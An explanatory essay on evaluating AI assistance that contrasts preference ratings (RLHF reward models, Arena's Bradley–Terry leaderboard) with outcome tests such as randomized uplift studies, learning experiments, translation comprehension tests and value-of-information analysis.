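# Grading AI help by what the recipient can then do

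## What AI help is, and the ways to grade it

People ask AI systems for answers, explanations, advice and step-by-step plans, then use them for tasks such as sitting an exam or fixing a bug. When an AI system does a whole job on its own, graders can inspect the finished job. Help is harder to grade because its value depends on what the person does next. Developers and researchers mainly grade it by asking people how good it looks or by measuring what people can do after receiving it.

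A basketball problem shows how the two can differ. A player scores 345 points in 15 games, and in every game she makes 4 one-point free throws and 5 two-point shots. How many three-point shots does she make per game? In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people questions like this and showed them two plans for each, both written by a language model. One plan for the basketball problem uses season totals. It subtracts all the points from free throws and two-pointers, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divides by 15 games. The other plan uses a single game. It divides 345 points by 15 games to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

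Both plans lead to the right answer, and most people expected the season-totals plan to help them more. The experimenters then gave each person one of the two plans at random. On the first try, 30% of those who followed the season-totals plan got the answer right, compared with everyone who followed the per-game plan. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people chose the plan that looked familiar, since common advice is to sum before dividing. Only about seven people tried each plan on average, so a single question like this is weak evidence. But it shows that one could separately grade whether a plan is correct, how much people expect it to help, and how much it actually helps them.

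AI help can be graded on the text itself, on the person's opinion of the text, or on what the person then does. A teacher could check every step of the season-totals plan and find no mistake, and people thought well of it, but they mostly got the answer wrong. When the experimenters reviewed 100 failed attempts, some by people and some by an AI agent, they found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

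The *recipient* is the person who receives the help and then acts, though in some experiments a second AI model takes this role. A *preference rating* is a person's judgment of how good a response is, given as a score or as a choice between two responses. An *outcome test* scores what the recipient does with the help, or after it, against a known standard. That standard is usually the *ground truth*, the correct answer, which the experimenter knows in advance (3 in the basketball problem).

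*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) graded all three objects in one study of programmers. It graded the text by scores on coding benchmarks, which check whether the code a model writes works, and used seven language models whose scores differed. Then 243 programmers spent 35 minutes on coding tasks, some with one of the models and some with none. The experimenters counted how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied code from its chat replies, and took this as a sign of preference. Accepting a suggestion is an action, but it records only what the programmer thought of the text at that moment. For the outcome, the experimenters counted finished tasks and timed them. Better benchmark scores went with more productive programmers, but the differences in productivity were not proportional to the differences in scores.

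Developers use preference ratings to train models as well as to compare products. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people look at pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Nobody could rate every response a model produces during training, so developers use a statistical rule to turn these comparisons into scores and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how highly people would rate an unrated response. Training then adjusts the original model to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely. If people approve of the help that serves them best, this procedure makes that help more common, but no step in it checks whether they do.

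There are three main kinds of outcome tests. In reading and learning tests, people read or study with the help and then answer questions on their own. Tests of decision accuracy count how often a person decides correctly, such as on a diagnosis, when shown an AI's advice. Studies of people working with AI measure the speed or quality of the joint work, often compared with the person alone and the AI alone. All three rest on the idea that the value of help lies in how it changes the recipient's choices, which decision theorists study as the value of information.

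### Uplift, and why chance should decide who gets the help

A recipient who scores 70% with an AI's help might have scored 70% without it. The useful measure is therefore the *uplift*, which is the average score with the help minus the average score without it. If 100 students average 14 out of 20 questions right with an AI tutor, and 100 similar students average 12 without one, the uplift is 2 questions, or 10 percentage points. If the first group averages 11 instead, the uplift is minus 1 question.

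*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other ways people use the word "uplift." The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, has used "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI has applied the word to gains from one model version to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because "uplift" suggests improvement, and some of these studies find that people do no better with AI.

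The subtraction is easy. The hard part is finding two groups that one may fairly subtract. Each person has two possible scores, one with the help and one without, and an experimenter only ever sees one of them. Statisticians build on this in what they call the potential outcomes framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one could see both:

| Person | Score without help | Score with help |
|---|---|---|
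| Ana | 8 | 9 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 |
| Dan | 3 | 4 |

The help adds exactly one point to everyone's score, but now the four choose for themselves whether to take it. If Ana and Ben, the stronger pair, take it, they average 8.5 and the other two average 3.5, so the help appears to add 5 points. If Cleo and Dan take it instead, as struggling students well might, they average 4.5 while Ana and Ben average 7.5, so the same help appears to lower scores by 3 points.

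Drawing lots can still produce such lopsided splits, but on average they favor neither group. There are six ways to give the help to two people out of four, and the six apparent uplifts average exactly 1. With hundreds of people, lopsided splits become rare, and the result of a single experiment will usually be close to the true figure.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomized tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own software projects, and then a simulated coin flip decided, for nearly every task, whether they could use AI on it. If the developers had defined their tasks after the coin flip, they might have split the work into smaller pieces when they had AI and so seemed faster. The average time was 19% longer for tasks with AI than for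 tasks without it, but at the end of the study the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

That figure is for the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the experiment, has since tried to update it, but people's choices again affected the data. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The coin flip still divided the submitted tasks fairly, but developers did not submit many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. For developers who returned from the first study, METR now estimates that AI cuts time by 18%, with a confidence interval running from 38% less time to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size.

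### When to measure

An experimenter can test recipients while they still have the help, just after it is removed, or days or weeks later. A test at either of the last two times is an *unaided test*. The timing can change whether the uplift is positive or negative.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) measured at all three moments. Students wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then took a quiz about those programs twice.

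| Moment | ChatGPT | Web search | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score, with the help | 89% | 69% | +20 |
| Recall quiz, right afterwards | 41% | 53% | −12 |
| Same quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% | −13 |

The ChatGPT group was already behind at the first quiz, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot over the two days. The analysis included only 55 students. The test also changed, from writing a program to answering questions about it from memory, so the table cannot show that the ChatGPT users had become worse at writing programs.

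An experiment in Turkish high schools comes closer to testing the same skill twice. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students one of two maths tutors, or neither. Both tutors ran on GPT-4. "GPT Base" was a plain chat window, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions, developed with input from teachers, to give hints rather than solutions. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The students then sat an exam without AI. The GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had had no tutor, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

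Anyone grading these tools on the practice session would have recommended both. On the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base did worse than those who had practiced without AI, and the very large lead that GPT Tutor users had in practice was gone. Both grades are valid, because someone who will always have the tool may care mostly about the practice results, while a school cares about the exam results.

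Tests taken without AI still need comparable groups, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Adults recruited online solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then did three more alone. The AI group solved 57% of those three and the control group 74%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with GPT-5 could meet that requirement without knowing any fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which made the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. In a second experiment, the researchers instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a gap of 6 points rather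 than 17.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating such results narrowly, specifying the people, the task, the comparison and the period. A narrow statement of the second experiment's result might be that, among US adults recruited online, having GPT-5 for eleven fraction problems lowered the share they solved alone immediately afterwards by about 6 points, compared with having no AI. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the loss lasts or appears in other work.

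Some of that evidence, though, favors AI help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students randomly chosen to be allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The trial behind Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, which used a different assignment and a longer gap before the test, found the opposite. In that trial, 120 students worked with or without ChatGPT. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert.

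People's scores with AI help can be a misleading guide to their scores without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used aided scores to predict the unaided scores of people who had asked the AI for help, and the prediction was too high. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that, in a game where players tried to hold as many discs as possible, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 across 97 people). Players who had practised with AI did not reliably beat the others in the unaided rounds, but they rated their own success higher.

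## The case for grading help by ratings

Developers turned to ratings because their automatic measures were poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted to train OpenAI's models to summarise Reddit posts. Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but its scores correlated poorly with people's judgments of quality. Researchers also usually trained models to imitate human-written summaries, and this training doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing the wrong synonym.

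The OpenAI team instead paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained models on their choices. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

The team judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. One could test that directly by giving people the summary and asking them questions about the post. But that test requires writing the questions and finding readers who have not seen the post, whereas a labeller can read two summaries and pick one.

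Bai and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used ratings for open conversation, where there is usually no reference text to compare a reply with. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that their dataset holds 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. It also describes a website where anyone can compare answers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or votes "tie" or "both are bad." The site, which is now a company called Arena, reveals the models' names only after the vote.

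### How choices become scores

Each vote records only which of two answers one person preferred. To rank hundreds of models from such votes, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor a single score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The odds that A wins are e^(a − b), so adding score gaps multiplies the odds. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the rating model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Arena can therefore rank models that nobody has compared directly. However, the rating model cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

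To find the scores, a computer starts with a guess and adjusts it to fit the votes. The penalty for each vote is minus the natural logarithm of the winner's predicted probability of winning. If the scores give A a 78% chance of beating B, the penalty is 0.25 for a vote for A and 1.51 for a vote for B. Widening the gap between the two scores makes the first penalty smaller and the second larger. If A wins 78 votes out of 100, the total penalty is smallest when the predicted chance is also 78%. With hundreds of models, the computer minimises the total over all pairs at once.

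Arena rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings before publishing them. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305. In chess, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If Arena's scale works the same way, Carbon's 222-point lead over Granite gives it odds of 10^(222/400), or about 3.6 to 1, so it should win 78% of their decisive votes. Against Argon, which it leads by 7 points, it should win 51%.

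Scoring is harder for a reward model than for Arena, which had about 8,000 votes on each model by early 2024, because a reward model must score individual responses that nobody has compared with anything. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a layer that outputs a single number. During training, the network scored two summaries of the same post, and the team put the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the summary the labeller chose scored 2 and the other scored 1, the formula gave that choice a 73% chance, and the penalty was 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the penalty was 1.31. Training adjusted the network to lower the average penalty over tens of thousands of such choices.

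The trained network can score any summary, but what it learned from the rated summaries has to carry over to new ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the related point that the Bradley-Terry formula applies directly to chatbot leaderboards but less straightforwardly to reward models.

Arena has voters choose between answers rather than mark them out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, it is hard to hold a large crowd to one marking standard. Even one person's standard can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher too. Yet in 2024, when most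 of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not trend up or down, so the harsher standards did not change how voters ranked the models.

### What ratings can grade

Ratings are quick and cheap to collect because the experimenter needs no answer key, control group or surprise test 45 days later. Arena's voters also write the questions for free. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and its text leaderboard alone now has 9.2 million. Because people keep bringing new requests, developers cannot train a model on the exact questions in advance, as they could with a fixed exam.

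Ratings also cover tasks that have no correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter. Chiang and colleagues write that for many complex tasks, finding a definitive ground truth is "not only challenging but sometimes unattainable." One can accept this argument and still use outcome tests elsewhere. NVIDIA, the chip maker, advises users of its own comparison tool to collect votes when judging something subjective, and to use something else when they have ground truth and a metric for it. Arena collects votes even on code, which can be run and tested.

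Even where an outcome test exists, it may miss much of what people want from help. Two people can send equally good emails even if one of them spent an hour on hers and hated it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have AI draft. Across 750 choices, people mostly wanted help with the emails that took the most effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference. An experimenter who graded only the finished emails would miss the effort saved. The experimenter could also measure time and boredom, but someone choosing between two kinds of help can weigh all of this at once.

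The same study gives a reason to ask people for choices rather than explanations. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as their most important consideration. A rule based on what they said mattered predicted 57.7% of their choices, and a rule based on their actual choices predicted 61.3%. Neither did much better than always guessing the more common answer, which would have scored 55.2%. The scenarios were imaginary, so the choices show what help people wanted, not whether that help would have served them.

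### Who decides what counts as help

When LMArena, now called Arena, was becoming a company, it wrote, "We believe human preferences are essential to building better AI." It called those preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex," and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute. The company adds in its *FAQ* that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion."

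One argument against outcome tests is that whoever designs the test decides what the help is for. An exam without AI, like the one in the Turkish experiment, makes sense for a school. But an adult might ask for a worked solution because she needs the number for a tax form and never wants to see the formula again. A developer that marks the answer down because she learned nothing from it is replacing her goal with its own. If she rates the answer instead, she can judge it by what she wanted from it.

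I think this argument is strong about people's goals but weak about how to reach them. The woman with the tax form is the authority on whether she wants to learn the formula, but not on whether the solution is correct or which of two explanations would teach her more if she did want to learn. In the experiment with the basketball problem, everyone's goal was to solve the question, and the experimenters asked which plan would help with that.

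Respect for users' own goals also does not by itself justify a leaderboard, because a ranking adds up the votes of people who want different things. If 70% of voters like chatty answers and 30% like terse ones, the chatty model ranks first, and a developer who follows the ranking will serve the minority worse. Letting each person choose a model would respect both groups.

### How companies use ratings in 2026

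In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue at Arena, a preference leaderboard, had reached $100 million a year. Arena earns this money by selling AI laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how its users judge models, a service that was then eight months old.

Laboratories also submit unfinished models to Arena under codenames, and the votes help them decide which version to publish. LMArena named Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI among the laboratories most active on the site, and said it shares some of its data with developers to help them improve their models. Ratings therefore influence which models reach the public, as well as how models are trained and ranked.

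If a laboratory tests ten equally good versions this way and publishes the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winner was probably lucky. Fresh votes after the release would correct this error over time, but they would not correct a preference that voters share.

### Better raters, rubrics and later ratings

Defenders of ratings accept that a quick vote by a stranger is a rough measure, and they have several ways to improve it.

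One way to improve ratings is to choose or train the raters. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes on Arena agreed well with experts' votes. An expert can catch a wrong step that a beginner would miss, but may be a poor judge of whether a beginner could carry out the correct steps.

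A written rubric tells raters what to look for. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their largest model trained on feedback got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written ones. On these scores, its biggest advantage over imitation-trained models was in coverage. A rubric makes ratings easier to interpret, but whoever writes it decides what counts as good, which removes some of the freedom that made ratings attractive.

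Developers can also correct for known biases in the votes. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company found that voters favoured the answer on the left in one kind of comparison. It added a term for position to the Bradley–Terry formula so that this advantage would not count towards a model's score. Arena uses the same method for style, since longer or more heavily formatted answers can win votes for that reason alone. Style is harder to correct for than position, which is plainly irrelevant, because if headings help people find what they need, correcting for them removes some of the value that the ratings should measure.

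I think the most promising change is to ask users for their ratings later, because someone who has run a program knows more about it than someone who has only read the code. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out whole jobs with tools such as web search. It assigns models to work sessions at random and does not ask users to compare two answers. It records whether the user finally marks the task a success or a failure, whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages, and whether the agent's fixes satisfy the user after a correction.

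Signals like these need careful design. Until Arena changed its score for corrections in September, the score counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Users who have finished a task also can't see how it would have gone without the help. The experienced developers studied in early 2025 misjudged AI's effect on their speed even after finishing their tasks.

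### The assumption behind ratings

Balepur and colleagues write that grading by preference assumes that users "accurately select what helps them." This is close to true by definition for some kinds of help, since someone who enjoyed a story can hardly be wrong about having enjoyed it. But a person who rates a study plan or a bug fix before using it is predicting whether it will help.

The best reply to the objection that individual ratings are noisy is that a majority can be reliable even when many voters are wrong. If each voter has a 60% chance of picking the more useful of two answers, and the voters err independently, a majority of 101 voters will pick the more useful answer about 98% of the time.

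It fails if voters tend to make the same mistake, as they may have with the season-totals plan. If each has only a 40% chance of picking the more useful answer, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and more votes will make it wrong more often.

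## The case for grading help by what the recipient then does

An outcome test measures whether the help works, so nobody has to guess. If most people misjudge which plan is easier to follow, as they may have done with the basketball problem, they will vote for the harder one, but the test will record their wrong answers when they use it.

The best argument for these tests comes from decision theory, but researchers were already running them on machine translation decades before language models existed.

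### Translations and summaries

Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave 64 technical staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories eight passages from a Russian journal of electrical engineering. Each person read four passages translated by an IBM computer and four translated by people, then answered multiple-choice questions from memory. Since engineers might know some answers already, another 27 people took the test without reading the passages. In a second experiment, 32 people could look back at the passages while answering.

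| What people had read | Questions right, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 |
| Machine translation, from memory | 28.4 |
| Human translation, from memory | 32.7 |
| Machine translation, with the passage at hand | 32.2 |
| Human translation, with the passage at hand | 34.1 |

Readers of the machine translations answered 13.8 more questions correctly from memory than people who read nothing, and readers of the human translations answered 18.1 more, so machine translation gave about three quarters of the benefit of human translation. When readers could look back at the text, it gave 90% of the benefit, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

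Readers' opinions of the two kinds of translation were much further apart. After the first experiment, 87% of the readers Pfafflin asked called the human translations adequate, but only 10% said the same of the machine translations. Most of the others thought the machine translations were good only for deciding whether to order a better one. A laboratory that went by these opinions would have paid for many human translations that taught its engineers little more than the machine versions did.

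The readers' opinions had some basis, though. They took 4.6 minutes on average to read a machine-translated passage and 3.7 to read a human-translated one, and Pfafflin suspected that their opinions reflected this extra effort as well as annoyance at the grammar. Part of the extra time went away with practice, since reading time fell from 5.1 minutes for the first machine-translated passage to 3.8 for the fourth.

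Other researchers were unconvinced. An appendix published by ALPAC (1966), a committee that advised the US government on machine translation, described earlier methods, including Pfafflin's, as too laborious, arbitrary or unreliable to win general acceptance. Carroll (1966) argued that any evaluation of a translation must ultimately rest on subjective judgments, because people could presumably use an objective measure of the text itself, such as a way of counting words, to produce translations in the first place. That is a good argument against counting words, but it doesn't apply to comprehension tests, which measure the reader.

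The US government ran a much larger outcome test, called SUMMAC, on summaries in 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional information analysts did a version of their normal work. In the main task, an analyst read either a full news article or a computer-made summary, without being told which, and decided whether it was relevant to a given topic. The experimenters compared these decisions with relevance judgments that other people had already made from the full articles.

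| Text shown | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (F-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59 | 0.67 |
| Summary of any length | 33 | 0.64 |
| Summary of at most 10% of the article | 20 | 0.53 |
| First 10% of the article | 23 | 0.42 |

The F-score runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if analysts find most of the relevant documents and most of the documents they pick are relevant. With summaries of any length, analysts took little more than half the time they took with full articles, and the small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The bottom row is a control that uses only the first tenth of each article, which requires no summarising program. Analysts decided less accurately with that text than with summaries of about the same length, so the summarising programs were more useful than simply cutting articles short.

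### Why summary researchers turned to counting words

SUMMAC showed that summaries help, but it did little to show which program wrote the best ones. In the main task, when summaries could be any length, the only significant differences in F-score among the 11 programs were between the top two and the bottom one. In a second task, analysts sorted documents into categories, and none of the 14 programs differed significantly in accuracy. The analysts worked 16 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,000 hours in total, so a developer who changes a program every week can't wait for this kind of evaluation.

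A third part of SUMMAC suggested that summaries could be graded with less manual work. Evaluators wrote questions that a good summary should answer, marked the answers in the original articles, and checked by hand how many of those answers each summary contained. A program then measured how much the words of each summary overlapped with the marked answers. The correlation between its scores and the hand scores was above 0.97.

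Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, took the idea further with the word-overlap score that OpenAI's researchers later found wanting. The basic version of the score is

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the human summaries that also appear in the new one) / (all N-word sequences in the human summaries)

A computer can calculate this score in moments, but Lin showed how it can go wrong. Suppose the human summary is "police killed the gunman," which contains three two-word sequences. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of them, "the gunman," so both score one third, though they report opposite events. Lin designed another version of ROUGE that accounts for word order across the whole sentence, and it scores "police kill the gunman" higher.

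Lin argued for scoring summaries automatically because even simple grading by hand, on the scale of the annual US summarisation contests, would take over 3,000 hours. Those hours were for people to rate the quality and coverage of summaries, and Lin tested the automatic score, ROUGE, by how well it matched people's coverage scores. ROUGE was therefore a substitute for human ratings, and a high correlation with them could not show that a reader would make better decisions with a summary, because the ratings had not measured that.

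### Bringing people back into the test

Research on explaining AI predictions had a similar problem. Researchers would declare that some type of model, such as a list of rules, was easy to interpret, and then try to build better models of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that this relied on "you'll know it when you see it." They wanted explanations to be tested on what they were claimed to do. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, the best evidence is how well doctors diagnose with it, and a good baseline is how well they do with an explanation written by a person.

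Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted that such experiments are hard to run, so they also described two easier kinds of test. In the first, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting an AI's output from an explanation of how it works. Another such task is choosing the better of two explanations, which is a preference rating. They describe it as a test of whether an explanation looks right on its face. The second kind involves no people and uses a stand-in measure, such as the number of rules in the model. It is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure correlates with better understanding.

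Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, extended the demand from explanations to AI systems in general. They called for more "centaur evaluations," in which a person and an AI solve a task together and get a joint score. The designer has to decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. On their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, they write the joint score as

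Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0), and the two together score f(K, L). The uplift for the person is f(K, L) − f(0, L). One can also ask how much the score rises with each extra minute of the person's time. If it doesn't rise at all, the person is adding nothing.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson give two main reasons for such tests. The first is that they measure helpfulness directly, while a test that an AI takes by itself can't show whether people understand its explanations or can catch its mistakes. The second is that developers improve whatever popular benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that test AI working alone encourage them to build AI that replaces workers.

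In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue the second reason more strongly and sketch a first experiment. Programmers would fix real bugs from open-source projects alone, with an AI in real time, or by passing work back and forth with it. The AI would also try the bugs alone. The programmers would take an unaided test before and after, to see whether working with the AI had taught them anything. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone benchmarks for quick screening and use full tests with people mainly for systems close to release.

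The economic reason is open to dispute, but the case for outcome tests does not depend on it. Someone who is happy for AI to take over bug-fixing entirely could still want to know whether an AI's explanation of a bug helps the programmer who reads it. Some outcome tests also measure help that nobody wants people to have. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, researchers who study whether an AI could help someone design a biological weapon are essentially evaluating a person and an AI as a team.

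### What help is worth

Decision theory defines the value of a piece of information as the expected payoff of the best decision one can make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision one can make without it:

V = E[ max over *a* of E( u(*a*, θ) | *s* ) ] − max over *a* of E( u(*a*, θ) )

Here θ is the fact unknown to the decision-maker, *a* is a possible choice, u is the payoff from that choice, *s* is the content of the help, and E means an average weighted by probability. The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker makes the best choice given each possible *s*.

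Suppose someone has to accept or reject a claim that has a 60% chance of being true, and her only goal is to be right. Without help, she does best to accept it, which gives her a 60% chance of being right. An AI then writes her a polished essay concluding that the claim is true. It would have written an equally polished essay with the same conclusion if the claim were false, so reading it should leave her estimate at 60%. The essay has no value to her because she still does best to accept the claim and is no more likely to be right.

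A second AI writes clumsy notes, but its verdict is right 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Over 100 such claims, its verdicts would come out like this on average:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Notes say "true" | 45 | 10 |
| Notes say "false" | 15 | 30 |

When the notes read "true," the claim is true in 45 cases out of 55, or 82%. When they read "false," it is false in 30 out of 45, or 67%. The recipient does best by following the notes in either case, which gives the right answer in 75 cases out of 100. Always answering "true" without the notes would be right in 60, so the clumsy notes raise accuracy by 15 percentage points.

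The polished AI reaches the same conclusion whatever the truth is. No single essay can show this, so a rater who sees one essay and one set of notes is unlikely to discover it. An outcome test with a mix of true and false claims will expose it, because people who rely on the essays will do no better than people who accept every claim.

The value of the notes also depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose 80% of the claims are true. The notes are still right 75% of the time, but someone who accepts every claim is now right 80% of the time. Even when the notes mark a claim false, it is true in 20 cases out of 35, so the best policy is to ignore the notes, and their value is zero. A reader who follows them is right 5 percentage points less often than one who accepts every claim.

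*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives medical examples of this point. An AI that mainly summarises an X-ray an expert has already studied may add little for her, though it could help someone less expert. But an AI that seems useless alone can be decisive when combined with a doctor's judgment. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, and they drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. Testing the AI alone would not show how much it adds for this doctor.

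### What help contains and what people do with it

The value V can never be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. Real people can do worse with help than without it, like the reader who trusted the notes when 80% of the claims were true. One can connect V to uplift by defining a person's shortfall as the gap between her actual score and the best score anyone could get from the information she had. Then

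uplift = V − (shortfall with the help) + (shortfall without it)

Amin and colleagues prove a version of this for people who already make the best decisions they can alone, which makes the last term zero. For such people, help does harm exactly when the loss from misusing it exceeds the value of the information in it. In the earlier case, 60% of the claims are true. If the clumsy writing puts a reader off, so that she follows the notes half the time, at random, and otherwise accepts the claim, she will be right 67.5% of the time. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, out of the 15 she would gain by always following the notes.

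The last term matters a lot for plans and explanations. A perfect reasoner could solve the basketball problem from the question alone, so the formula gives every plan for it a value of zero. Yet the people who tried it did far better with one plan than with the other, entirely because that plan reduced their mistakes more. The formula explains why useful help may look bad, but it can't replace the experiment.

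People can get much less from help than it contains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which people judged videos of faces, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total available information value. People's decisions carried about 15% without the AI and 30% with it, a large improvement but still less than half of what the predictions offered. A developer who saw only the improvement might try to make the AI more accurate, when helping people use the existing predictions would bring a bigger gain.

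*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) divides such losses by where they arise. People may start with the wrong idea of how common something is, misread what the AI shows them, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or draw the right conclusion and then choose badly. They may also misunderstand the task.

Researchers can conclude that people's decisions were flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to support it.

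They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are delayed. The researchers find that people who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice from the AI. But nobody can say what the participants should have done, because whether to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time depends on how common delays are, as the example with the notes shows.

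Despite this criticism, the researchers know which group scored higher if participants were randomly assigned to see the explanations. But they can't say that people reasoned badly, or which kind of mistake a better design should fix.

Hullman and colleagues also want experimenters to judge a decision by what the person could have known. Under one payoff rule they describe, the best policy is to skip a flight once the chance of a delay passes about 36%. Someone who skips a flight with a 40% chance of delay has chosen well, even if the plane then leaves on time.

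### Someone has to choose the task

That 36% comes entirely from the payoffs, which the experimenter picks. This is the main weakness of outcome tests, and it can reverse a result. When 80% of claims were true, a reader who trusted the clumsy notes was right less often than one who accepted everything. Suppose a reader loses 3 points for accepting a false claim and 1 for rejecting a true one. Over 100 claims, a reader who accepts everything accepts 20 false claims and loses 60 points. A reader who follows the notes accepts 5 false claims and rejects 20 true ones, losing only 35 points, so with these payoffs the same notes help.

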